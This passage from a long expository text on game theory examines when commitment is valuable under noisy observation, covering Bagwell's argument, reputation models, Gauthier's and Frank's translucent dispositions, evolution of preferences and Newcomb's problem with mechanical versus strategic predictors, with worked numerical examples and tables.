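| Bound to S | Bound to C | Can all free leaders play S? | Can all free leaders play C? | Free leader's equilibrium payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
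| 0% | 0% | No | Yes | 4, 4.01 or 4.99 |
| 0% | 2% | Yes | Yes | 4, 4.01 or 4.98 |
| 2% | 0% | No | No | 4.99 |
| 2% | 2% | Yes | No | 4.98 |

When both types are present, copying the signal is the follower's best plan whatever the free leaders do, so there is only one equilibrium.

A bound type has this effect only if it is more common than signal errors. If only 0.5% of leaders are bound to C, free leaders must still sometimes play C to bring the total up to 1%, and the equilibrium is mixed again. But a more accurate signal now helps, unlike in Bagwell's model, because it can make errors rarer than bound leaders, however rare those leaders are.

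### A leader whose costs are private

Few firms are bound to one output, but a leader may well know things about itself that the follower doesn't. Maggi's *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* examines how uncertainty about the leader's type and noise in the follower's observation affect the value of commitment. Without private information, Maggi's leader produces only the Cournot quantity in every pure equilibrium.

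The duopoly used earlier shows what private information can change. Suppose that the leader's cost per unit is $30 on average but varies by an amount that only the leader knows, and that the follower's reading of the leader's output contains a random error. Both are normally distributed. Leaders with lower costs make more, so a high reading may reflect either a high output or an error. For each unit by which the reading exceeds what the follower expected, the follower raises its estimate of the leader's output by

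*b* = variance of output / (variance of output + variance of reading errors).

The follower then cuts its own output by *b*/2. Knowing this, a leader with average costs makes 120/(3 − *b*) units. The same formula, with *p* in place of *b*, applied when the follower saw the leader's output with probability *p* and otherwise saw nothing, so *b* has the same effect as a probability of being observed.

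If all leaders have the same costs, their output does not vary in a pure equilibrium. Then *b* is zero and the leader makes 40 units, however small the errors are. If costs have a standard deviation of $3 and the follower's measurement errors have a standard deviation of 2 units, *b* is one half, and the leader makes 48 units and earns 1,728. If the standard deviation of the errors is only 0.3 units, the leader makes 59.7 units and earns almost the full Stackelberg profit of 1,800. But if the standard deviation of costs is only 3 cents, the leader makes about 40 units even with these smaller errors. The value of commitment in this pure equilibrium therefore depends on how much leaders' costs differ relative to the size of the follower's measurement errors.

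### When a chance of commitment is worth nothing

Adolph and Wolfstetter reach the opposite conclusion about an incumbent firm whose type is also unknown. They start from Selten's *chain-store paradox* of 1978, in which an incumbent faces possible entrants in a series of markets, one after another. With payoffs that fit their model, an entrant gets 0 if it stays out, 0.5 if the incumbent accommodates it and −0.5 if the incumbent fights, while the incumbent gets 2, 0 and −1 respectively. The incumbent has no reason to fight in the last market, so fighting in the one before cannot deter anyone, and the same reasoning applies back to the first market. Every entrant therefore comes in and the incumbent never fights, although one would expect a firm with many markets to fight early to deter later entrants.

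In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson resolved the paradox by assuming a small probability that the incumbent is predisposed to fight. Ordinary incumbents then imitate this type, and entrants stay out until the last few markets. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts suggested in the same year that the predisposition might come from an earlier commitment, such as a contract that rewards managers for fighting.

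Adolph and Wolfstetter ask whether a rational incumbent would make such a commitment. In their model, entrants see the incumbent's plan with a slight error, and the incumbent has only a small probability of being able to bind itself to a plan. The only sequential equilibrium outcome there is the one Selten described, in which every entrant comes in and the incumbent never fights.

Suppose that the plan includes a fight, and call the last market where it does so market *k*.

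1. After market *k*, every incumbent accommodates, so entrants come in whatever they believe. An incumbent that isn't bound therefore has nothing to gain by fighting in market *k*.
2. An incumbent that can bind itself will plan the fight in market *k* only if this keeps the entrant out. Entrants are sure what the plan is and treat any contrary signal as an error, so they would not notice if the incumbent dropped a useless fight from it.
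3. Before market *k*, an unbound incumbent behaves exactly as the plan requires, since that is what keeps the next entrant out. The entrant in market *k* has therefore learned nothing about which type it faces.
4. The probability of a fight is still the initial one, which is too low to deter entry. The entrant comes in, so the incumbent would have done better to leave the fight out.

In Kreps and Wilson's model, the tough incumbent fights by nature. Adolph and Wolfstetter instead let the incumbent choose, and every incumbent that can commit chooses the same plan. Only the incumbent knows whether it can commit, but this creates no doubt about which plan it would choose if it can.

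The signal also reports only what the incumbent announces. An incumbent that cannot bind itself loses nothing by making the same announcement, so it does, and the follower cannot learn its type from the signal either. This assumption matters as much as the freedom to choose. Suppose that in the running example 5% of leaders cannot bind themselves and will end up playing C. If the signal reports announcements, all leaders announce S. The follower is then 95% sure of S and gives way after either signal, so a leader who can commit does better by committing to C. If instead the signal shows, with a 1% error rate, whether the leader is bound to S, the follower copies the signal and the leader benefits from committing to S. Their result is therefore a reason to verify the binding mechanism and not just the promise. The result also depends on ruling out randomized plans, which they acknowledge might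 preserve the value of commitment.

Levine and Martinelli (1998), in *Reputation with noisy precommitment*, consider private information about how long the game will last. The leader commits to one action and then faces a series of followers, who get a noisy signal of that action. Because the noise fades with time, a leader with a long series ahead may have a reason to play the Stackelberg action. But followers who expect this may ignore the signal, as in Bagwell's model.

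The leader's private information about how many followers to expect does not create enough doubt about its action. A leader who expects only a few followers has less reason to commit, since most of them will get poor signals, but such leaders are gone by the time the signals are accurate. A follower who arrives late can therefore infer that the leader expected a long series, and may again be certain of its action. Levine and Martinelli show that commitment regains its value if the leader may also choose another action by mistake and the signal is informative enough. Since even a leader who expected a long series may have made a mistake, late followers still have something to learn from the signal.

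### Earning a reputation

A leader that meets many followers in turn may not need to bind itself. It can keep playing S until followers expect it. In the standard model, each follower plays once, at the same time as the leader, and sees only noisy signals of the leader's past actions.

Repetition makes a reputation possible but does not guarantee one. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) analyzes a game with the same incentives as the running example. In the example's payoffs, its result is that a patient leader whom everyone knows to be free can get anything from 4 to 5 − ε/(1 − 2ε) in equilibrium when errors are not too common. The upper limit equals the payoff in the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium, 4.99 at a 1% error rate. In the simplest of the better equilibria, the leader plays S half the time, and each follower is more likely to give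 way if the last signal was s. The leader is willing to mix only if playing S raises the next follower's probability of giving way by one half, or slightly more if the leader cares less about later payoffs.

A small chance that the leader is bound to S raises the lower limit. Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, studied what a patient player gets in any Nash equilibrium of such a game. If followers think the leader might be bound to S, a free leader who is patient enough is guaranteed almost 5. If they also think the leader might be bound to play S slightly more than half the time, a patient free leader is guaranteed almost 5.5, the most that any public commitment could bring.

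*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) presents a short proof by Olivier Gossner. Gossner measures each follower's prediction error by *relative entropy*, the average over possible signals of the logarithm of the ratio of true to predicted probability.

1. A free leader can play S every time, just as the bound type would, so its equilibrium payoff is at least what this imitation would bring.
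2. Let μ be the probability that followers initially give to the bound type. Whatever they expect of other types, they must give any sequence of signals at least μ times the probability it would have if the leader always played S.
3. The logarithm of true over predicted probability for the whole sequence is therefore never more than −ln μ. Since this total is the sum of the errors made in each round, the expected errors of all followers together cannot exceed −ln μ, however many followers there are.
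4. A follower stands firm only if it thinks S no more likely than C. Its expected error is then at least ln 2 + ε ln ε + (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε), which is about 0.64 at a 1% error rate.

If μ is one in a thousand, −ln μ is 6.9, so at a 1% error rate, on average at most about 11 followers (6.9/0.64) will stand firm against a leader who always plays S. Each of them reduces the leader's payoff by 2, which hardly matters if thousands of followers are still to come. The table applies this bound to a leader who values each round's payoff 0.1% less than the previous round's.

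| Error rate | Followers who stand firm, at most (average) | Payoff the leader can secure | Highest payoff if followers know it is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8 | 4.978 | 4.990 |
| 10% | 18.8 | 4.962 | 4.875 |
| 25% | 52.8 | 4.894 | 4.500 |
| 40% | 343 | 4.314 | 4.000 |

In the one-shot running example, commitment has no value when the error rate is above 25%, and a bound type that makes up one leader in a thousand is too rare to matter when 1% of signals are wrong. Neither limit applies here, because followers can combine many signals. At a 1% error rate, two s signals in a row, each from a round where a free leader would have played C, raise the probability of the bound type from 0.1% to about 91%.

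The bound depends on followers seeing evidence even when they refuse to give way. Mailath and Samuelson describe a firm whose customers first decide whether to buy. If nobody buys, nobody learns how much effort the firm would have made. In one equilibrium, customers never buy and the firm earns nothing, even though customers think the firm might be the type that always works hard.

A reputation for following a policy is harder to build than one for taking an action. Suppose a shop promises a refund to every customer with a faulty product. Other customers see how many refunds it gives but not how many people deserved one. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2024) analyzes cases like this, where observers see what the leader does but not the private information it responds to. The paper finds that the leader can still secure its Stackelberg payoff, but only under extra conditions on the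 strategy it wants to be known for.

Followers must also know what a bound leader's record looks like. A firm committed to good service still gets occasional complaints, and customers may wrongly treat them as evidence against the commitment. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, shows that even a tiny misunderstanding of this kind can remove the benefit of a reputation. Suppose that playing S produces an s 99% of the time, but followers expect 99.5% from a bound leader. No way of playing can produce such a record, and a sufficiently patient leader then gets no more than it could if followers knew it was free. If followers instead expect 98%, a reputation can still help the leader, but it is a reputation for playing C about 1% of the time.

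This result applies to leaders patient enough for a tiny difference to show. It takes about 1,200 observations to shift the odds tenfold between a record of 99% and one of 99.5%, so a leader who expects to meet a few hundred followers has much less to fear from the misunderstanding.

### Why reputations fade

Fudenberg and Levine's payoff bound applies to the leader's average payoff, calculated at the start and weighted toward early rounds. Cripps and colleagues asked what happens to the reputation itself. They assume that every signal can follow any action (full-support noise), that signals eventually reveal any fixed way of playing, and that the bound leader's action is not part of an equilibrium of the one-shot game. Under these assumptions, if the leader is free, followers become certain of this in the long run in every Nash equilibrium.

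The reason is close to Bagwell's argument. If followers never ruled out the bound type, then after a long record they would have to expect a free leader to play S too, since otherwise the record would let them tell the two types apart. They would then give way whatever the latest signal showed. A free leader would eventually realize this and play C, contrary to their expectation.

Once followers have firm beliefs, a single C barely hurts the leader, because they attribute a stray c to noise. But repeated Cs gradually reveal that the leader is free. Under perfect observation, a reputation can last forever, because the first C reveals that the leader is free and every later follower can respond by standing firm.

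Mailath and Samuelson give an example that combines both results. With an error rate of one third and the running example's payoffs, a leader known to be free gets 4. If followers think the leader might be bound to S, a patient enough leader can expect at the outset to get at least 4.75. Yet in one equilibrium with such a payoff, a free leader and its followers will almost certainly end up playing C in every round. The results are compatible because Fudenberg and Levine fix the followers' initial doubt and consider increasingly patient leaders, while Cripps and colleagues fix the leader's patience and wait until the doubt has become too small to protect the leader.

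A follower's payoff can therefore depend a great deal on when the follower arrives. In the running example, followers get 2 while the reputation lasts and 4 after it is gone, so they would rather come late. In Mailath and Samuelson's version, a firm chooses how much effort to make, and customers would rather come early because they benefit from that effort.

Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing the uncertainty about types. For example, a restaurant may change hands from time to time without its customers noticing, so they can never be sure what the current owner is like, even from a long record.

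### Committing to a lottery

In the running example, the leader's most profitable commitment is to play S just over half the time, which would give it a payoff of almost 5.5 if the follower knew the exact odds. A follower who sees only a limited number of past plays has to estimate those odds. In *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, Muthukumar and Sahai (2019) study a follower who is sure that the leader has committed to some fixed odds but doesn't know the leader's payoffs. This follower responds to the frequencies it has observed. Bagwell's problem cannot arise, because the follower has no expectation strong enough to override the evidence.

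However, the best mixed commitment usually leaves the follower almost indifferent, so a slight sampling error can change its reply. If the leader plays S exactly half the time and the follower sees an odd number of plays, the follower will see more C than S half the time. The leader therefore averages 4.5, less than the 5 it would get by always playing S, and more observations do not help. Muthukumar and Sahai prove that this kind of loss persists in any game where the leader has two actions, its best commitment is mixed and its payoff drops suddenly when the follower changes its reply.

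The remedy is to play S more often than necessary, which gives up a little of the ideal payoff. In the running example, the best frequencies are as follows.

| Plays observed | Best frequency of S | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5.00 |
| 3 | 91% | 5.04 |
| 11 | 77% | 5.18 |
| 101 | 62% | 5.37 |
| 1,001 | 54% | 5.45 |

Muthukumar and Sahai show that the shortfall from such a shift shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observed plays. In simulated security games, where a defender guards one of five targets and an attacker has seen the defender's earlier choices, the shifted commitments did much better on average than the theoretically ideal ones, even after many observations. A commitment to a single action needs no such shift, since observers of a leader who always plays S see only S.

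## Dispositions that others can partly see

A reputation takes many rounds to build, so strangers who deal with each other only once have no record to go on. They may still be able to judge each other's character from a face, a voice or a conversation. Some philosophers and economists argue that this is enough to make commitment worthwhile, because others notice when a person is really disposed to cooperate and cooperate in return.

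The usual test case is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two people choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose that each starts with a payoff of 1, and that cooperating lowers a person's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the other person does, but the other person's cooperation is worth 2. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the probability that the other person cooperates by at least one half, the same responsiveness that the leader needs in the running example.

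### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

The philosopher David Gauthier made the best-known argument of this kind in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A *straightforward maximizer* always does what serves it best at the time, and so defects. A *constrained maximizer* cooperates with people it expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. Gauthier asks which it is better to be.

Whether constrained maximizers do better than straightforward maximizers depends on how well others can see their dispositions. If people are *transparent*, everyone knows everyone else's disposition. Constrained maximizers then cooperate with each other and nobody can exploit them, so they do better as long as there are others like them. If people are *opaque*, nobody can tell the two kinds apart, and straightforward maximizers do better whenever anyone cooperates. Gauthier thinks real people are *translucent*,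 meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

His condition for translucent people uses three quantities:

- *p* is the probability that two constrained maximizers who meet recognize each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the probability that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one fails to recognize it and gets exploited.
- *r* is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.

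With the payoffs above, a constrained maximizer expects 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* and a straightforward one expects 1 + 2*rq*. Constraint is better if

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If half the population is constrained, constrained maximizers do better than straightforward ones only if the chance that two of them recognize each other when they meet (*p*) is more than three times the chance that a straightforward maximizer exploits one of them when they meet (*q*). For example, if *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, constrained maximizers average 1.3 and straightforward ones 1.2. If only a fifth of the population is constrained, the same values of *p* and *q* leave constrained maximizers worse off, with an average of 1.00 compared with 1.08.

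This calculation assumes that two constrained maximizers either both cooperate or both defect. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds the possibility of accidental exploitation, where one cooperates and the other doesn't. Suppose each person independently misreads the other with probability ε and acts on the reading. A constrained maximizer then averages 1 + *r* − ε and a straightforward one 1 + 2ε*r*, so constrained maximizers do better when *r* is greater than ε/(1 − 2ε). At an error rate of 1%, they do better if they make up slightly more than 1% of the population.

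### If people choose their dispositions

Gauthier treats the share of constrained maximizers as given. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, explains why several critics found this inconsistent. Gauthier's agents know that others are reasoning about them when they decide whether to cooperate, yet they treat everyone else's disposition as fixed when they choose their own. But if constraint is the rational choice, other rational people will also choose it, and everyone can work this out.

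Bagwell's argument then applies. Gauthier's constrained maximizer estimates what the other person will do from everything it knows, not just its latest impression. If everyone is sure to choose constraint, a constrained maximizer who sees signs of a cheat will conclude that the signs are misleading and cooperate. Someone who chose to be a straightforward maximizer would therefore get 3 from everyone instead of 2. So universal constraint cannot be an equilibrium at any positive error rate, while universal defection can.

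As in the running example, there is also a mixed equilibrium. Suppose the error rate is 1% and constrained maximizers cooperate when they think the other person is more likely than not to be constrained too. If 99% of people choose constraint, someone who appears unconstrained is equally likely to be constrained or not, so constrained maximizers are undecided about cooperating. If they cooperate in about half of these cases, constrained and unconstrained people both receive an average payoff of 1.98, and nobody gains by switching.

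Constraint survives more easily if the disposition also fixes how people respond to signs. In a population of constrained maximizers who defect after every bad sign, even when they have excellent reasons to think it is false, each averages 1.99 at a 1% error rate. A straightforward maximizer among them would average 1.02, and a person who cooperated regardless of the signs would average 1.98, so no one would gain by switching to either disposition. But someone who always defects after a bad sign is following a rule rather than estimating what the other person will do.

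Franssen reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Gauthier's argument works for a single rational person who enters a population of simple rule-followers, but when two rational people face each other, both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

The argument has a gap even when dispositions are perfectly transparent. If two constrained maximizers each cooperate only when they expect the other to, both may wait for the other and defect. Mintoff discusses a fix by the philosopher Richmond Campbell, in which each looks for something more definite in the other, such as a readiness to return cooperation when moving second. Others then need to see an agent's plan rather than its action.

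The disposition must also hold when the time comes to act on it. Derek Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, denies that a disposition's usefulness makes it rational to act on it. He imagines two transparent people on a desert island. One threatens to explode a bomb unless the other becomes a slave, and the other's only protection is to become someone who ignores threats. It may be best to acquire that disposition, but this doesn't show that ignoring a threat is rational if the other person is going to carry it out. A person who accepts Parfit's view and can still reconsider will defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Gauthier thus needs people whose dispositions bind them, and Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, objects that Gauthier does not explain how anyone internalizes such a disposition.

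### Emotions as signals

The economist Robert Frank uses emotions to explain both what binds people to a disposition and how others can see it. People who feel guilty when they cheat have a reason not to cheat even when nobody would find out, and strong feelings are hard to hide. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, gives the example of blushing. A blush that reveals a lie is embarrassing, but someone known to blush easily has an advantage when others are deciding whom to trust.

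Frank's 1988 book, *Passions Within Reason*, adds that telling honest people from dishonest ones takes effort. Suppose an honest person can spend effort *k* to check possible partners and deal only with another honest person. Checking brings 2 − *k*, while trusting whoever comes along brings 2*r*, where *r* is now the share of honest people. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if *r* is below 1 − *k*/2.

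If *k* is 0.5, this threshold is 75%. When fewer than 75% of people are honest, the honest ones check and earn 1.5, while the dishonest can deal only with each other and earn 1, so honesty spreads. When more than 75% are honest, nobody checks, the dishonest earn 1 more than the honest, and honesty declines. The population settles at 75% honest, with some honest people checking and others not.

This resembles the earlier case of a follower who pays to see the leader's move, except that nobody has to randomize between honesty and dishonesty, because the mix of honest and dishonest people already creates uncertainty. Observers who know that 25% of people are dishonest still don't know whether a particular stranger is, so the blush remains informative. Bagwell's argument therefore rules out an entirely honest population but not this mixture.

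### Believing that a change of mind will show

People might also cooperate because they *think* others can read them. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) considers someone who intends to cooperate and wonders whether to defect instead. This person believes the other player will cooperate with probability β, but will notice a change of mind with probability α and, if so, defect. Cooperating costs *c* and gives the other player *b*.

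1. If the person cooperates as intended, the expected payoff is β*b* − *c*.
2. If the person defects, the other player's chance of cooperating falls to (1 − α)β, so the expected payoff is (1 − α)β*b*.
3. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when αβ*b* ≥ *c*.

A person cooperates if αβ, the responsiveness they expect, is at least *c*/*b*. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, someone who expects to give themselves away 60% of the time will cooperate if they think the other player is at least 83% likely to cooperate. If the benefit is ten times the cost, αβ only has to reach 0.1. Capraro and Halpern cite an experiment with that ratio in which nearly 80% of people cooperated.

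The model also fits the finding that larger groups contribute more to a shared pool. If each contributor gets back half of every dollar anyone puts in, contributing everything is rational for such a person when αβ times the number of other players is at least 1. With two other players, αβ must be at least 0.5, but with ten it need only be 0.1. The model also fits an experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, in which 37% of people cooperated when they didn't know the other player's choice, but only about 10% did when they knew it. In the model, people have less reason to cooperate once they know the other player's choice, because that choice has already been made and can't respond to theirs.

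These successes are weaker evidence than they look. Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that a rival theory, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, predicts the same patterns in all the dilemmas they study. They also concede that people arguably have no good reason to believe they are translucent in most laboratory games, where anonymous players interact through computers. They suggest that people bring the belief from everyday life.

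Bagwell's argument does not refute this explanation of behavior, which requires only that people hold the belief. The belief could be correct in the model, where someone who sticks to cooperating never looks guilty by mistake, so a guilty look proves a change of mind. Such evidence can support cooperation with certainty, as can inspections that never raise a false alarm. If innocent people sometimes looked guilty too, Bagwell's argument would apply, and a change of mind would go unpunished. People who always cooperate would not discover this, because they never find out what would have happened if they had defected.

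### What evolution does with partly visible preferences

If upbringing or evolution shapes dispositions, nobody has to choose them, and nobody can predict a particular person's disposition by working out the best choice. Economists have studied this case with models in which people act on their preferences, while their material payoffs determine which preferences spread. *Evolution of Preferences*, by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007), covers cases where people see a partner's preferences always, never or with some probability in between. When preferences are always visible, only outcomes that are efficient for the pair can be stable. When they are never visible, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, and every strict equilibrium is stable, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

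They also find, surprisingly, that an inefficient strict equilibrium may become unstable however small the chance of seeing a partner's preferences. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose a few newcomers join a population of defectors. The newcomers cooperate only when they see that their partner is another newcomer. If they make up a share *r* of the population and see a partner's type with probability *v*, they average 1 + *rv*, while everyone else gets 1. The newcomers spread even if *r* and *v* are tiny, because they never cooperate with a defector.

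*A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that this depends on the kind of signal. If signals are almost uninformative instead of rare and fully revealing, all strict equilibria are stable, however often people receive the signals. To see why errors matter so much in the example, suppose that one person in a thousand is a newcomer and that everyone's reading of their partner is wrong 1% of the time. About ten in every eleven people who look like newcomers are then defectors. Newcomers who trust their readings average 0.991, less than the 1.00 that defectors get, so they die out.

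The same newcomers do well once they are common. If they make up 95% of the population, they average 1.94 and defectors about 1.02. With a 1% error rate, they need a share of about 1%, as calculated above, to do better than defectors. Bagwell's argument therefore applies to inherited dispositions unless enough people already differ from the rest. Cooperators who are rarer than errors have almost no effect on what others believe, like the leaders bound to one action in the previous section.

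Visible preferences can also benefit a player in games that don't involve trust. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, argue that in almost every game, a player gains from preferences that differ somewhat from its real interests. Suppose that one firm's manager in the earlier duopoly acts as if each unit cost $27 to make instead of $30. If the rival knows this, the firm makes 42 units, the rival makes 39 and the firm earns 1,638 instead of 1,600. If the rival doesn't notice and makes 40, the firm earns 1,596. The firm gains 38 when the rival sees the bias and loses only 4 when it doesn't, so even a fairly small chance of being seen makes the bias profitable on average. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007) extends this kind of analysis to preferences that others observe only imperfectly.

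### Do these models assume what they need?

All of this assumes that dispositions are visible. The economist Larry Samuelson warned in 2001 that the evolutionary results depend heavily on observable preferences, and that a convincing theory would also have to explain why preferences are observable. In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), the game theorist Ken Binmore accuses Gauthier and Frank of committing the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy". He adds that Charles Darwin considered and rejected the idea that people can reliably signal their dispositions through involuntary expressions, and that any newspaper contains plenty of accounts of successful deceit.

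Binmore explains cooperation between strangers differently. Somewhat more than half of people cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory, because the game reminds them of everyday situations in which they will meet the same people again. With experience, they learn that this game is different. He cites two surveys of experiments on contributing to a shared pool, both of which found that about 90% of participants end up contributing nothing. This is a difficulty for Capraro and Halpern, since it suggests that people's belief in their own translucency fades when nobody reacts to a defection. It applies much less to Gauthier or Frank, whose arguments concern people who can see and talk to each other.

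The best reply to the objection that these models assume visible dispositions is that people have reasons to make their dispositions visible. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* points out that when people can choose their partners, they can leave those who exploit them, and cooperative people have a reason to advertise that they are cooperative. The models also don't need dispositions to be anywhere near transparent. Successful frauds show that *q* is above zero, but Gauthier's condition depends on the ratio of *p* to *q*. News reports are a poor guide to that ratio, since they rarely cover the deals that people turned down because the other side seemed untrustworthy.

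But dishonest people have the same reason to advertise. As Parfit notes, it would be best to appear to have the useful disposition while remaining free to act otherwise. A sign of honesty stays informative only if dishonest people find it harder to produce, which is plausible for a blush but not for a firm handshake or a friendly manner. If they learn to fake the sign, *q* rises toward *p*, and Gauthier's condition fails in any population because it always requires *p*/*q* to exceed 2.

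## Newcomb's problem: what kind of predictor rewards commitment

Gauthier and Frank wrote about people who often misjudge each other's dispositions, but in Newcomb's problem the observer almost never does. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969).

An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone (*one-boxing*) or both boxes (*two-boxing*). Earlier, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left it empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this, but not the prediction. In Nozick's version, the predictor has never been wrong about the agent's choices, as far as the agent knows, and has often been right about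 other people in the same situation.

*Causal decision theory* recommends the action with the best effects. It recommends two-boxing because the agent's choice cannot change what is already in the box, and two-boxing brings $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that would be the best news. It recommends one-boxing because that would be a strong sign that the box is full.

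According to the commitment explanation, if the agent was already disposed to one-box when the predictor examined it, that disposition caused the predictor to fill the box. The agent's later choice doesn't affect what is in the box. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) draws the problem this way, with an arrow from the agent's disposition to the prediction. Causal decision theorists can accept this. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who knows about the boxes before the prediction, and can bind themselves to one-boxing, should do so.

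The agent is then a leader whose commitment is a disposition, and the predictor is a follower who receives a signal of that disposition. Whether the commitment benefits the agent depends on how the predictor uses the signal.

### A predictor that follows a fixed rule

A mechanical predictor fills the box whenever it classifies the agent as a one-boxer and leaves it empty whenever it classifies the agent as a two-boxer. If it classifies each kind of agent correctly 99% of the time, a committed one-boxer gets 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. A two-boxer gets the visible $1,000 plus a 1% chance of the million, which averages $11,000.

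| Accuracy | One-boxer's average | Two-boxer's average | Gain from being a one-boxer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 |
| 75% | $750,000 | $251,000 | $499,000 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 | $199,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 | $0 |

Each percentage point of accuracy lost reduces the gain from being a one-boxer by $20,000, so noise lowers the value of the commitment gradually. Bagwell's argument does not apply because this predictor ignores its prior expectations. It would leave the box empty after a "two-boxer" reading even if every previous agent had been a one-boxer.

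One-boxing costs $1,000 and a full box is worth $1,000,000, so commitment is worthwhile once responsiveness exceeds 0.001. Any accuracy above 50.05% is therefore enough, whereas the running example requires 75%.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) observes that the literature on Newcomb's problem generally treats the predictor's behavior as fixed, while game theory would treat the predictor as a player with its own aims.

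### A predictor who knows what to expect

Now suppose the predictor is strategic. It wants only to be right, knows the agent's payoffs, and gets the same 99% accurate reading. In the table, it gets 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

| | Predictor fills the box | Predictor leaves it empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent one-boxes** | $1,000,000, 1 | $0, 0 |
| **Agent two-boxes** | $1,001,000, 0 | $1,000, 1 |

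This is Bagwell's game. Two-boxing earns the agent $1,000 more whatever the predictor does, and the predictor does best to fill the box for a one-boxer and leave it empty for a two-boxer. If the agent were certain to one-box, the predictor would expect this, dismiss any "two-boxer" reading as an error and fill the box anyway. The agent could then take both boxes and get $1,001,000. In the only pure equilibrium, the agent two-boxes, the predictor leaves the box empty after either reading, and the agent gets $1,000.

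Another equilibrium resembles the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. As in the running example, the agent one-boxes with probability 0.99, so after a "two-boxer" reading the predictor is indifferent between filling the box and leaving it empty. After a "one-boxer" reading, the predictor always fills the box.

Let β be the probability that the predictor fills the box after a "two-boxer" reading. A one-boxer finds a full box with probability 0.99 + 0.01β, and a two-boxer with probability 0.01 + 0.99β. The agent is indifferent when the difference between these equals the required responsiveness:

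0.98(1 − β) = 0.001.

So β is about 0.999. The predictor leaves the box empty after only one in 980 "two-boxer" readings and fills it after all the others. Among 100,000 agents, the results are roughly as follows:

| | Full box | Empty box | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 98,999 | 1 | 99,000 |
| Two-boxers | 999 | 1 | 1,000 |

The predictor correctly predicts the choices of 99% of the 100,000 agents, but 99.9% of two-boxers still find the million. One-boxers and two-boxers both average about $999,990. Commitment is still valuable in the sense used for the duopoly, because the agent would get only $1,000 if the predictor had no reading. But no single agent gains by being a one-boxer. Everyone, including the 1% who take both boxes, benefits from a predictor who expects one-boxing.

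In a third equilibrium, the agent one-boxes only 1% of the time, and the predictor fills the box after about 1 in 1,000 "one-boxer" readings. The predictor is again right 99% of the time, but the agent averages only $1,010.

The mixed equilibria assume that the predictor reads what the agent will actually do, even if the agent decides by lottery. The forum post *How to formalize predictors* lists two alternatives for an agent who flips a coin. The predictor might learn only the odds, or it might see a random sample drawn with the same odds as the agent's choice. A strategic predictor that already knew the odds would learn nothing from the sample, so it would respond to the sample only if the agent one-boxed exactly half the time. It would then be right only half the time, unlike the reliable predictor in Newcomb's problem. These difficulties disappear if 99% of agents are firmly disposed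 to one-box and 1% to two-box, because reading an agent's disposition then also means reading its choice.

A strategic predictor behaves like a mechanical one when both kinds of agent are more common than its errors, which seems to be the case. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, quote Nozick's remark that people divide almost evenly on the problem, and in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers 39% favored two-boxing and 31% one-boxing. A strategic predictor facing these philosophers would act on every reading, and committed one-boxers would average $990,000. But if two-boxers persuaded all but 0.5% of people, the predictor would attribute "one-boxer" readings to error, and the remaining one-boxers would get nothing. The value of being a one-boxer therefore depends partly on whether other people still disagree about the problem.

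### Why "right 99% of the time" is not enough

Four quite different predictors can have the same record.

| Predictor | Correct predictions | Full boxes among one-boxers | Full boxes among two-boxers | Gain from being a one-boxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 99% | 99% | 1% | $979,000 |
| Strategic, 99% of agents one-box | 99% | 99.999% | 99.9% | $0 |
| Strategic, 1% of agents one-box | 99% | 0.1% | 0.001% | $0 |
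| Fills every box, 99% of agents one-box | 99% | 100% | 100% | −$1,000 |

An agent therefore cannot tell from a predictor's overall accuracy whether commitment pays. In the pure equilibrium the predictor is right every time, yet a one-boxer would get nothing. The agent needs to know how often one-boxers find a full box and how often two-boxers do. Commitment pays if the first probability exceeds the second by more than 0.001.

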